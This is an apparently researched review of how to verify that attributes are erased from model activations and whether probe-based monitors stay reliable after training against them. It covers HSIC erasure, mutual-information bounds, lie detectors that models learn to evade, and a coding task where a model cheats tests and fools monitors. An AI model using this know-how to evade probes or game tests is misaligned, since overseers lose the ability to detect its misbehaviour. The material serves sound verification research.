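A model can spread the parity over more bits. In the table, the activations are ten fair bits and HSIC uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| How the model stores Z | Covariance of Z with each bit | Mutual information | Best linear threshold rule | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one bit | 0.25 for that bit | 1 bit | 100% | 0.014 |
| Parity of two bits | 0 | 1 bit | 75% | 0.003 |
| Parity of all ten | 0 | 1 bit | 62% | 0.00000004 |

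The activations determine Z completely in all three rows. The kernel is characteristic, so HSIC is never exactly zero, but in the last row a verifier would need millions of examples to distinguish HSIC from sampling noise. A lookup table with 1,024 entries would learn Z from about ten thousand examples. Training that minimizes HSIC can reward switching from a higher row's encoding of Z to a lower row's, just as it rewards actually removing Z.

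### What linear erasure guarantees

Developers who want to remove an attribute Z often edit the activations directly. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) studies *linear guardedness*, the condition that no linear predictor of Z beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently when every activation has zero covariance with Z.

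One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing each example with the mean of its class cannot raise the average loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes all examples identical, so the predictor gives the same output for all of them. Every linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant predictor.

Their eraser, LEACE, rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the directions that covary with Z, and then undoes the rescaling. Among all affine maps that achieve linear guardedness, it changes the activations least in mean squared distance. After LEACE was applied to embeddings of short biographies from BERT, an early language model, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance.

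The guarantee is about convex losses, so it doesn't carry over to the numbers verifiers usually report. Parity shows this for accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can also be informative under AUROC even when the group means are equal. Suppose honest answers always score 0, while lies score +1 90% of the time and −9 the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so the score passes the test for linear guardedness, but a lie outscores an honest answer 90% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.9.

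The guarantee also covers only the prediction of Z over all cases together. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between genders in how reliably a classifier recognized people's true profession. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose back to 0.158 after they refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, although these were still linearly guarded.

Later layers of a network can recover information that a linear probe cannot. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane, where opposite quadrants share the same value of Z. The parity example has this layout when ±1 replaces 0 and 1. A four-class softmax classifier can identify the quadrant, even though the boundaries between its classes are straight. If the predicted quadrant is encoded as four separate inputs, one per quadrant, a second linear classifier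 can then output Z without error.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They took BERT embeddings from which another linear eraser had removed gender, and jointly trained such pairs of classifiers to recover it. Four to eight intermediate classes were enough to recover almost all of the information. These classifiers were built for that purpose. In a separate test with two classes at a time, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less than adversarial ones. A verifier facing an optimizing developer should still worry more about the adversarial classifiers, because training can produce them.

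They also prove that, on balanced data, if no linear classifier predicts Z with accuracy more than ε above chance, the decision rates of any two-class linear classifier differ between the groups by at most 4ε, summed over both decisions. The premise concerns accuracy, so equal group means do not guarantee a small ε. In the parity example ε is 0.25, and the rule A + B ≥ 1 answers 1 for everyone with Z = 1 and for half of those with Z = 0. The rates therefore differ by 0.5 for each decision, and the total of 1 equals the theorem's bound.

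### Nonlinear erasure and stronger classifiers

Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient training would get around linear constraints by encoding attributes nonlinearly. They also conjectured that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear classifier always damages other content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. A network could in principle encrypt the attribute. Researchers have since tried to hide attributes from nonlinear classifiers, mostly with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

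Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders, each of which lowers the HSIC between the representation and the unwanted attribute while keeping it high for the content to be preserved. They tested it on removing gender from the biographies and race, inferred from dialect, from two sets of tweets. In their main comparisons, the best earlier methods left classifiers able to predict the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator brought accuracy close to chance on all three datasets, even though they scored each representation by the most successful of ten nonlinear classifiers (three neural network runs and seven support vector machines).

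In an appendix to the same paper, Akbari and colleagues report a more worrying result. When they used a single large encoder instead of a series, their neural network classifiers fell to chance, so a verifier who relied only on neural network probes would have passed the model. A support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel still reached about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks reached about the same accuracy. They conclude that the attribute had been there all along and the networks had been hard to train.

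*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler objective. An encoder compresses the activations into a code, a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code and the attribute, and the loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the HSIC between code and attribute. When gender can be predicted from the code with about 56% accuracy (always guessing the larger group gives 53.7%), profession can still be predicted with 74% accuracy. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy is 56% to 61%. The comparison uses each method's best of five runs, so all of these figures make the methods look somewhat better than a typical run would.

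They then tested for remaining dependence on the attribute. Three other kinds of classifier stayed within about 7 points of chance when predicting it. They also ran a test based on HSIC itself, calibrated with 500 shuffles of the attribute labels, on 20 separate subsamples of held-out tweets. At the 5% significance level they used, about one false rejection in 20 is normal.

| Subsamples that reject independence, out of 20 | 1,000 examples each | 2,000 | 5,000 |
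|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either dataset | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After erasure, first dataset | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| After erasure, second dataset | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Training had reduced HSIC at least 67-fold, and with 1,000 examples the erasure looked perfect. With 5,000, HSIC still detected some remaining dependence. In this case, HSIC stayed useful for detection even after the developers had trained against it, provided the verifier had enough fresh data. The test doesn't show how much an attacker could gain from the remaining dependence, but the classifier results suggest that the gain was small.

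Another of their experiments shows that classifier accuracy can fall without any loss of mutual information. They examined maps that shift a language model's activations from "toxic" toward "non-toxic". One of these, MiMiC, matches the means and covariances of the two groups with a single affine map. Newly trained classifiers recovered toxicity from the shifted activations with 71% accuracy, down from 87%. The map is invertible, so it cannot have removed any mutual information between the activations and toxicity. When Simai and colleagues undid the map and trained the classifiers again, accuracy rose to 85%.

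Actually removing an attribute also hurts performance more when the attribute is correlated with the task. Akbari and colleagues varied the correlation between race and sentiment in a set of tweets. When the two were balanced, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell by nearly 15 points (from 72.4% to 57.8%). In cases like this, a developer under pressure to keep performance high has much more to gain from hiding the attribute than from removing it.

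### Lower bounds can show a leak but not its absence

A classifier that predicts Z from X proves that X contains at least a certain amount of information about Z. Every trained probe therefore gives a *lower bound* on mutual information, and so does a more elaborate estimator such as MINE, which trains a neural network T to maximize

$$E_{P(X,Z)}[T] - \ln E_{P(X)P(Z)}\big[e^{T}\big] \le I(X;Z).$$

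A researcher who wants a representation to contain more information can maximize a lower bound on the mutual information, because raising the bound far enough forces the mutual information up. But a developer who wants less information can reduce the lower bound to zero while the mutual information stays at one bit, as happens with a linear probe in the parity example. To force the information down, the developer would have to lower an upper bound far enough.

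Without assumptions about the encoding, a verifier cannot compute a useful upper bound on mutual information from test data. Suppose the space of activations is divided into cells so small that two examples almost never fall in the same one. Each cell is assigned the result of a fair coin flip, and Z is the result for the cell that contains X. X then determines Z, so their mutual information is one bit. But because almost every example falls in a new cell, the verifier cannot distinguish the sample from one in which X and Z are independent. A method that gives a valid upper bound 99% of the time for every possible encoding must therefore report a bound of at least one bit about 99% of the time, even when X and Z are independent.

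Every useful test avoids this argument by assuming that the dependence is simple in some way. Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that it is smooth, and the width of the kernel determines how smooth. This assumption is reasonable for a network that nobody has trained against the test, but training against the test searches for encodings that violate it.

Lower bounds have a limit of their own. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that, for every distribution, gives a valid lower bound with probability at least 99%. They prove that on N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, with probability at least 96%, its answer is at most

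$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

For a million samples this is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. The limit exists because a sample of size N rarely contains the same rare outcome twice, whether the distribution has a huge number of rare outcomes or only on the order of N². The verifier therefore cannot tell the two distributions apart, and a valid bound has to allow for the smaller one, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper's proof that a moderate sample is enough for an accurate estimate.

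The ceiling doesn't matter for a yes-or-no attribute, which contains at most one bit. It matters when an audit measures how much of a document or medical record a model's activations contain. An audit with a million samples can certify that they contain 47 bits of a record but never that they contain 1,000, so a developer gets no credit for reducing the leak from 1,000 bits to 100 and no penalty for increasing it.

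Estimators become noisy in the same range. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that even with the ideal network T, the variance of a close relative of MINE is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of samples. MINE approaches the same limit for large n. At one bit the bound is 1/n, which is harmless. At 10 nats, about 14 bits, reducing the variance to 1 takes at least 22,000 samples, and at 20 nats it takes at least 485 million. Contrastive predictive coding, a popular alternative, has lower variance, but its estimate cannot exceed ln n nats for a batch of n examples, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024.

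Song and Ermon also ran simple consistency checks on images, for example that the estimate is zero for independent inputs and doubles for two independent copies of the same pair. No estimator passed them all. Those that model the distributions separately did badly when the true mutual information was low, which is the case a verifier would face when trying to confirm a successful removal.

### Noise that limits every encoder

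An upper bound is available if it comes from the system's design instead of from test data. Suppose one activation X has average power E[X²] of at most P, because the system enforces this at run time, and the system then adds independent Gaussian noise N of variance σ². Everything downstream receives only Y = X + N. Shannon's capacity formula from the 1940s gives

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y) = h(Y) - h(N) \le \tfrac12 \log_2\!\Big(1 + \frac{P}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

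where h is differential entropy. The first step holds because Y depends on Z only through X. The last holds because Y has variance at most P + σ², and a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. The argument makes no assumption about how the model encodes Z, so training cannot find an exception to it.

At P/σ² = 0.01 the limit is 0.007 bits, so no classifier can exceed about 55% accuracy on a yes-or-no attribute whose two values are equally likely. The simplest encoding, +√P for yes and −√P for no, allows 54%, which is close to that bound.

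But the limit applies per dimension, and networks have thousands. If 1,000 dimensions all carry the same sign at this power, a receiver who adds them up is right 99.9% of the time. The formula allows this because the limit for all 1,000 is about 7 bits (1,000 × 0.007). To keep the total to 0.007 bits, the ratio in each dimension has to fall to 0.00001. An attacker who can submit one input 100 times and get fresh noise each time can also average the results, which raises the ratio from 0.01 to 1 and the limit to half a bit per dimension.

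A larger drawback is that the noise limits wanted information as well as unwanted information. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, 4,096 dimensions can transmit at most 29 bits of any kind. That could be enough for a component that only passes on a short verdict, but it would be far too little for the main activations of a language model. Instead of measuring outputs, the verifier must check that the system limits the signal's power, that the noise is independent, and that no other connection bypasses the noise. Differential privacy likewise gets its guarantee from noise in the mechanism, not from a test result.

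### Dependence given a third variable

Many properties concern dependence among otherwise similar cases. A lender's interest rates may legitimately vary with income, and income varies with age, so a verifier may want to know whether rate and age are independent *given* income. Conditional independence can differ completely from overall independence. In the parity example, B is independent of Z overall but equals Z among cases with A = 0.

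If the third variable has only a few values, a verifier can group cases by its value and test each group separately. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applies the same idea to erasure by requiring linear guardedness within each group of cases that share a task label. For continuous variables, *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects any particular dependent distribution at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than rejecting 5% of models at random.

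The reason is again that fine detail can hide information. Rate and age could both be functions of the distant decimal places of income. Given the exact income, both would be fixed and so trivially independent. But in any finite sample they would look as dependent as they do for a lender that does discriminate by age, so a test that never flags the first lender can't flag the discriminating one. Overall independence is easier to test in this respect, because shuffling the labels keeps false alarms at 5% for every distribution and still detects many real dependences.

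Shah and Peters propose a test in which the verifier predicts rate from income and age from income, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This keeps false alarms under control, assuming both predictions are accurate enough. But the statistic is a covariance, so a developer who trains against it can bring it to zero while leaving a dependence of another shape, such as higher rates for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers at each income. The verifier could instead sort borrowers into income bands, but wide bands will lead it to flag an honest lender, because older people may earn more even within a band, and narrow bands may each contain too few borrowers to detect anything.

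## What does probe accuracy show after a model has been trained against a probe?

Developers often try to remove an attribute from a model by training the model against a classifier that predicts the attribute. They then report the classifier's accuracy, and a value near chance is supposed to show that the attribute is gone. In monitoring, high accuracy is the good result, because a verifier needs a lie detector that still works on the finished model. For both purposes, the accuracy of the probe used in training is unreliable evidence, so the usual remedy is to train a new probe on the finished model.

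### The adversary was at chance, but a new classifier was not

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, compared the two kinds of classifier directly. A small network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a vector. A task classifier used the vector to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The researchers had deleted the emojis and user names that revealed the answers. The attribute to hide was the writer's race (inferred largely from dialect), gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

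Training was adversarial, as in Nasr and colleagues' work. An adversary learned to predict the attribute from the vector while the encoder learned to make the adversary fail, and λ set the weight of this goal in the encoder's training.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary lets both be trained in the same training step. It leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The update therefore changes the adversary's weights to lower its error and the encoder's weights to raise that error.

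For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. Accuracy was 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

The other tasks gave similar results. The figures below are the accuracy of a new classifier. In every row, the adversary's accuracy ended near 50%.

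| Task and hidden attribute | No adversary | One adversary | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | not tried |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

Adversarial training removed part of the signal, especially for race. The remaining signal is small in a single tweet but can accumulate over many tweets from the same person. If its errors were independent, a classifier that is right on 56% of single tweets would be right about 89% of the time by majority vote over 101 tweets.

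The last column shows the best of 14 settings. Larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, helped with gender and age but not with race. A higher λ helped in some cases, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier learned nothing. For race, two adversaries with different random starting weights were worse than one (57.4%), five were better (54.8%), and with ten the model could not learn its main task. No setting worked best everywhere, and none brought a new classifier down to chance. When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries increased the leak, from 60.6% to as much as 69.4%.

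### Why the adversary missed it

The gap surprised Elazar and Goldberg, who suspected that the encoder had overfit and learned to remove demographic information perfectly from the training tweets but not from others. To check, they trained new classifiers on the encodings of 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so even the encodings of the training tweets still contained demographic information.

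More likely, the adversary lags behind because it trains on vectors from an encoder that is already changing. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the best linear probe is right 92.1% of the time. A probe whose direction is off by 60 degrees is right 76.0% of the time, and one that is off by 90 degrees does no better than chance, even though the coordinates contain the same information. An encoder that keeps turning the signal away from the adversary's current direction can therefore hold the adversary at 50% without removing any information. Language models can change in this way. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that probes updated after every training step turned by up to about 90 degrees within 50 steps.

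The same pattern appears in biology. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a model to predict the age of mice from gene activity, against an adversary that predicted attributes such as which dataset a sample came from. The adversary's error rose and levelled off, as intended, but a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered a considerable part of the signal. It tended to recover less when the adversary had more weight, though not consistently. Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to the adversary's limited capacity and to attributes that correlate with age. Neither explains the gap in the tweet experiments, where the adversary and the new classifier had the same architecture and the labels were balanced.

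### A new classifier can also exaggerate

A refitted probe may pick up correlations that hold only in one collection of data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. The original tweets for these attributes came from only 436 people, so the researchers set aside test tweets from people who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, new classifiers predicted gender correctly for 53.7% of these tweets and age for 53.5%.

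On other sources, most of this small signal disappeared. Accuracy for gender was 52.6% on tweets from 100 other people, which is not significantly above chance, and 49.3% on hotel reviews. Age on blogs was an exception, at 55.1%. Classifiers fitted to the encoder trained without an adversary also did poorly on the other sources, where their accuracy for age fell from 67.9% to at most 51.0%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned quirks of the sample. They did not retest race and sentiment, the case where the original signal had held up on new tweets.

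A verifier should test a refitted probe on people and sources that were not in the probe's training data. Otherwise, a developer who has removed an attribute may fail the audit because of a chance pattern in the sample.

### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, studied probes used for monitoring. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no safety training. Each probe was a logistic regression on the model's activations, fitted to 500 of its responses to toxic internet comments. A separate classifier labeled the responses based only on their text.

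They trained against the probes in two ways. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the model wrote five responses to each comment. The response with the lowest probe score was labeled preferred and the one with the highest was labeled rejected, and training made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they also ran DPO using the text classifier to choose the responses. The second method fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss as a penalty.

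The table gives the AUROC of three groups of probes after training. Held-out probes are older probes that were not used in the training, and retrained probes are new ones fitted to the finished model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
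| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Retrained probes did well in every run that used a probe. Under the direct penalty with one probe, the training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, while a retrained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless responses alike and mostly preserved their order. If so, the model mainly learned to evade the probe, and the probe's ability to separate toxic from harmless responses hardly declined.

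The lowest AUROC, 0.770, came from a run that used no probe in training, so a verifier cannot conclude from a drop in a probe's accuracy that the developer trained against it. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses, and no gradient passes through the probe. The probes may therefore have stayed accurate because DPO put no direct pressure on the activations. This explanation is simpler than Wehner and Fritz's suggestion that DPO with a probe gives the model an incentive to preserve the features the probe uses. Part of the difference between the runs may also be noise. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, and in a sample of that size with 11 toxic responses, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.09.

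The direct penalty put pressure on the activations but barely changed the model's behaviour. Toxic responses fell from 38 to 35 in 100, which is well within chance variation. In a separate comparison with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised the penalty's weight to as much as 1,000, but the toxicity rate never fell below 32%, compared with 22% before fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when training against a probe succeeds.

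They ran each condition with a single random seed, on a model with only a billion parameters. Toxicity is also an easy case for refitting a probe, because it is visible in the output and an automatic classifier can label as many responses as a verifier needs, whereas lies are harder to label.

### Lie detectors that influence the reward

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a training scheme that rewards successful lies. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions to a chatbot, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts information the chatbot was given. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the chatbot's instructions mention that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children.

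Cundy and Gleave fitted a lie detector to 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. A lie that the detector missed received a reward of +2, a truthful answer +1, and a lie that it caught −1. These rewards represent raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector prompts them to check carefully. The researchers converted the rewards into preferences between answers and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them in two ways. The off-policy method, DPO, learned only from the answers in the dataset. The on-policy method, GRPO, used the preferences to train a reward model, then had Llama write eight answers to each question and reinforced those that the reward model scored highest.

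If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

This exceeds the reward for honesty only if t is below one third. Yet on-policy training produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers even when the detector caught up to 70% of the lies in the dataset. Nearly all of these models' own lies got past the detector, so the models had learned which kinds of lie it missed. Off-policy training kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

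Three factors decided whether a model became honest or evasive: how much it explored during training, the detector's true-positive rate, and the strength of the penalty for drifting from an honest reference model. On-policy training lets a model try many answers and find those that pass the detector, but even this generally produced honest models when the true-positive rate was above about 90%. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. Model size had no clear effect between one and eight billion parameters.

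Cundy and Gleave ran each trained model's answers through the original Llama and applied the probe to the activations there, so the trained models could lower their scores only by changing what they wrote. The experiment shows that training can find wordings that a fixed detector misses, but it does not test whether models learn to hide lies internally. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that a model can behave harmfully while its activations look harmless to a monitor, although some probe designs were harder to evade than others.

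Even the evasive models' scores contained some evidence of lying. In one on-policy run, 93% of answers were lies and almost all scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Scores were also elevated in an off-policy run where 85% of answers were honest, and the lower threshold would have flagged many truthful answers there. Choosing the right threshold again requires labelled answers from the finished model.

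### When refitting restores the signal

Refitting a probe works when training has shifted or rotated the signal but the verifier's class of probes can still detect it. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, new linear probes detected harmful text with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. This held whether the researchers had frozen the training probe, updated it continuously, or replaced it after every step. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 for new probes after training against continuously updated ones.

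*Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends the same precaution for researchers who edit activations directly. Before interpreting the result, they should fit a new probe to the edited activations, which takes only one probe fit. When the researchers erased a whole subspace, no linear probe they could fit detected the signal, so refitting can also confirm that an edit worked, at least for linear probes.

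A high AUROC shows that the model still represents the property, but the model may no longer misbehave. One of the Zurich and Tübingen models answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers tested their new probes on fixed collections of labelled text, not on answers that the finished models had written. The probes might do worse on the harmful answers that a finished model still gives, since those may be the ones whose activations look most harmless.

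Missing labels are the most practical obstacle to refitting a probe. Cundy and Gleave's detector needed about 3,000 examples of lies. Half the answers in their dataset were deceptive, so careful raters would have needed to check about 6,000 answers to find that many. If a finished model lied once in 1,000 answers, raters would have to check about three million. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that when deception is very rare, a verifier may have to train the detector on lies from another source.

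Lies told on instruction can be a poor substitute for lies told under pressure. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, a probe fitted to lies a model was instructed to tell reached an AUROC of 0.99 on other instructed lies. The same kind of probe reached only 0.73 on a benchmark of lies told under pressure, even before the model was trained against it. After that training, new probes scored 0.72 and 0.69 on the benchmark. Most of the drop from 0.99 came from the mismatch between the two kinds of lie, which refitting on the same labels could not fix.

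Refitting also fails when the model stores the property **in a form the probe's class cannot represent**. For example, refitted linear probes cannot reliably extract an attribute stored as parity, and linear erasure does not rule out such storage. The Zurich and Tübingen group tested for this effect by training models against a nonlinear detector made of 16 probes. New linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.87 for harmfulness, so they could still detect the property after training in these runs.

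**Refitting the probe during training** is a harder problem, because the developer then optimizes against the verifier's remedy of training a new probe. Nanda finds this more worrying than training against a frozen probe, though he presents that as an intuition that needs testing. If the probe was frozen, a verifier can probably train another that works, but repeated retraining may teach the model to represent things in ways that no such probe can use. The Zurich and Tübingen results are mildly reassuring. When the researchers fitted a new probe after every step, the best layer remained easy to probe, and only some later layers became harder. But their harmfulness training lasted just 50 steps and penalized the model for drifting from the original.

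The tweet experiments applied this kind of pressure for longer, and a new classifier's accuracy for race fell from 64.5% to 56.0%. Stronger methods, such as HSIC-based erasure, can bring even new classifiers close to chance, and then a low score from a refitted probe is as ambiguous as one from the original. To resolve that ambiguity, a verifier needs a type of classifier that the developer's training did not target, like the support vector machine that succeeded where Akbari and colleagues' neural networks failed.

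## Do detectors kept out of training stay reliable?

A verifier can keep detector B out of training while the developer trains against detector A, then use B to examine the finished model. If the model has learned to satisfy A while still misbehaving, B should reveal it. This works only if training against A does not also make B less reliable.

A simple model shows when it does. Suppose the detectors score an output as

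$$A = G + C + U, \qquad B = G + C + V,$$

where G is how strongly the output shows the misbehaviour, C stands for incidental cues that both detectors respond to, and U and V stand for cues that only one of them uses. If training lowers G, the model has improved and both scores rightly fall. If training lowers U, A falls while B stays high, and the verifier discovers the problem. But if training lowers C, both scores fall while the misbehaviour continues, so B only repeats A's mistake.

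Good accuracy before training doesn't show whether a detector kept out of training will stay reliable. Suppose a developer trains against detector A and keeps detector B out, and each catches 90% of cheating answers before training. B catches 90% of the cheats that A misses if their misses are unrelated, but none if they miss the same cheats. This overlap hardly matters before training, because A misses only one cheat in ten. After successful training against A, nearly all the remaining cheats are of the kind that A misses, so B's reliability depends on how well it catches that kind. A verifier could estimate this in advance by testing B only on cheats that A misses. Aether Research thinks such overlap may help predict which detectors fail together, but hasn't tested this.

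### Six detectors and a coding task that rewards cheating

Aether Research tested whether training against one detector damages others. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters, to write short programs. Its task score depended only on whether the code passed a test that the model could see, so it could get full marks with code that produced the expected answer without solving the problem. Runs without cheating never solved much more than 60% of the tasks, so the model could score higher by cheating. In each run with a penalty, the researchers subtracted one detector's suspicion score from the reward and tracked the other five detectors.

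Four of the six detectors were language models that rated each answer's suspiciousness from 0 to 10. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 was the weak monitor, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example cheats, and DeepSeek's chat model was the strong one, with 0.99. Each had one version that received only the final output and another that also received the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The other two detectors were linear probes, one for deception in general and one fitted to human-written cheats and honest solutions for these problems.

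As in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so only changes in the text could make them fail.

To measure how well a detector separates cheats from honest answers, the researchers used d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory. It is the gap between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations:

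$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheat}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}.$$

If both groups' scores are normal with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between a random cheat's score and a random honest answer's score has mean d′σ and standard deviation √2σ. The probability that this difference is positive is the AUROC, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(d'/\sqrt{2}\big).$$

A d′ of 0 corresponds to chance, and a d′ of 1 to an AUROC of 0.76. Near the top of the scale, d′ shows differences more clearly than AUROC does. AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.996 look almost the same, but they correspond to d′ values of 2.9 and 3.75.

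### Which detectors degraded

Most detectors lost a little separation even in the control runs, where no detector affected the reward, probably because a model that cheats more often also writes differently from the examples the researchers used to choose the detectors. The researchers therefore subtracted this loss from every other result. They also counted only runs in which the model at some point cheated on more than 10% of tasks.

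| Detector in the reward | What happened to the detectors held out |
|---|---|
| Either probe | All four language-model monitors degraded strongly, perhaps more than the other probe |
| Weak monitor | The probes degraded |
| Strong monitor | Most others seemed to get better at separating cheats from honest answers |

The model rarely found cheats that the strong monitor accepted. In the few cases where the strong monitor's average suspicion score for cheats fell, the weak monitor's fell by at least as much. Training against the weak monitor had less effect on other detectors. When it lowered the weak monitor's score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the general deception probe's score fell by only about 0.01.

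In one run, the model was trained against the weak monitor that read the chain of thought. Afterward, both weak monitors gave cheats low scores, while the probes gave everything high scores, and d′ fell to about zero in both cases. The strong monitor with access to the chain of thought still gave cheats high scores, but it now gave the model's honest answers high scores too, because they had come to resemble its cheats. This monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. A verifier who checked only whether cheats still scored high would have missed this decline.

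The evidence is thin. Aether Research trained a single model a few dozen times in a single environment, and many of the error bars are wide. The researchers extrapolated the figures for what happens when the strong monitor is fooled from small drops in score, often from 1.0 to 0.9. They also can't explain why a held-out detector sometimes degraded more than the one in the reward. They advise against trusting any individual number, and they say that before the experiments they could not have predicted even the direction of the spillover between probes and monitors. That unpredictability is itself a reason for caution, so a developer who says that a detector was held out still needs separate evidence that it is reliable.

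A held-out probe can also fail when nobody trains against any detector. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) trained models on the same coding task with ordinary reinforcement learning. As the models learned to cheat, the AUROC of general deception probes on their activations fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also became more likely to call this kind of cheating acceptable, which suggests that they no longer represented it as deceptive. A new probe fitted to cheating on this task still had an AUROC of 1.00. A verifier can avoid this problem by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the text, but this gives no information about what the trained model represents internally.

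### New thresholds for old detectors

Across Aether Research's runs, the detectors' suspicion scores for cheats tended to fall together, while their d′ values were less closely linked. If that pattern is real, held-out detectors are evaded more often than they are degraded, and a new threshold can restore some of their usefulness. The researchers are unsure how reliable this comparison is.

A new threshold helps much more with some failures than with others. The table starts from the strong monitor's original d′ of 3.75 and assumes normally distributed scores. The old threshold originally flagged 1% of honest answers, and the new one restores that rate.

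| | d′ | Cheats caught, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | Cheats caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.75 | 92% | 1% | 92% |
| All scores fall by 2σ | 3.75 | 28% | under 0.01% | 92% |
| Honest scores rise by 2.5σ | 1.25 | 92% | 57% | 14% |

In the middle row, the detector is evaded but not degraded, and a new threshold fully restores its performance. In the last row, the detector has the same d′ as the monitor in the bad run. Its AUROC is 0.81, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it misses six out of seven cheats. If 2% of all answers were cheats, only about 22% of its alarms would be real, compared with 65% before training.

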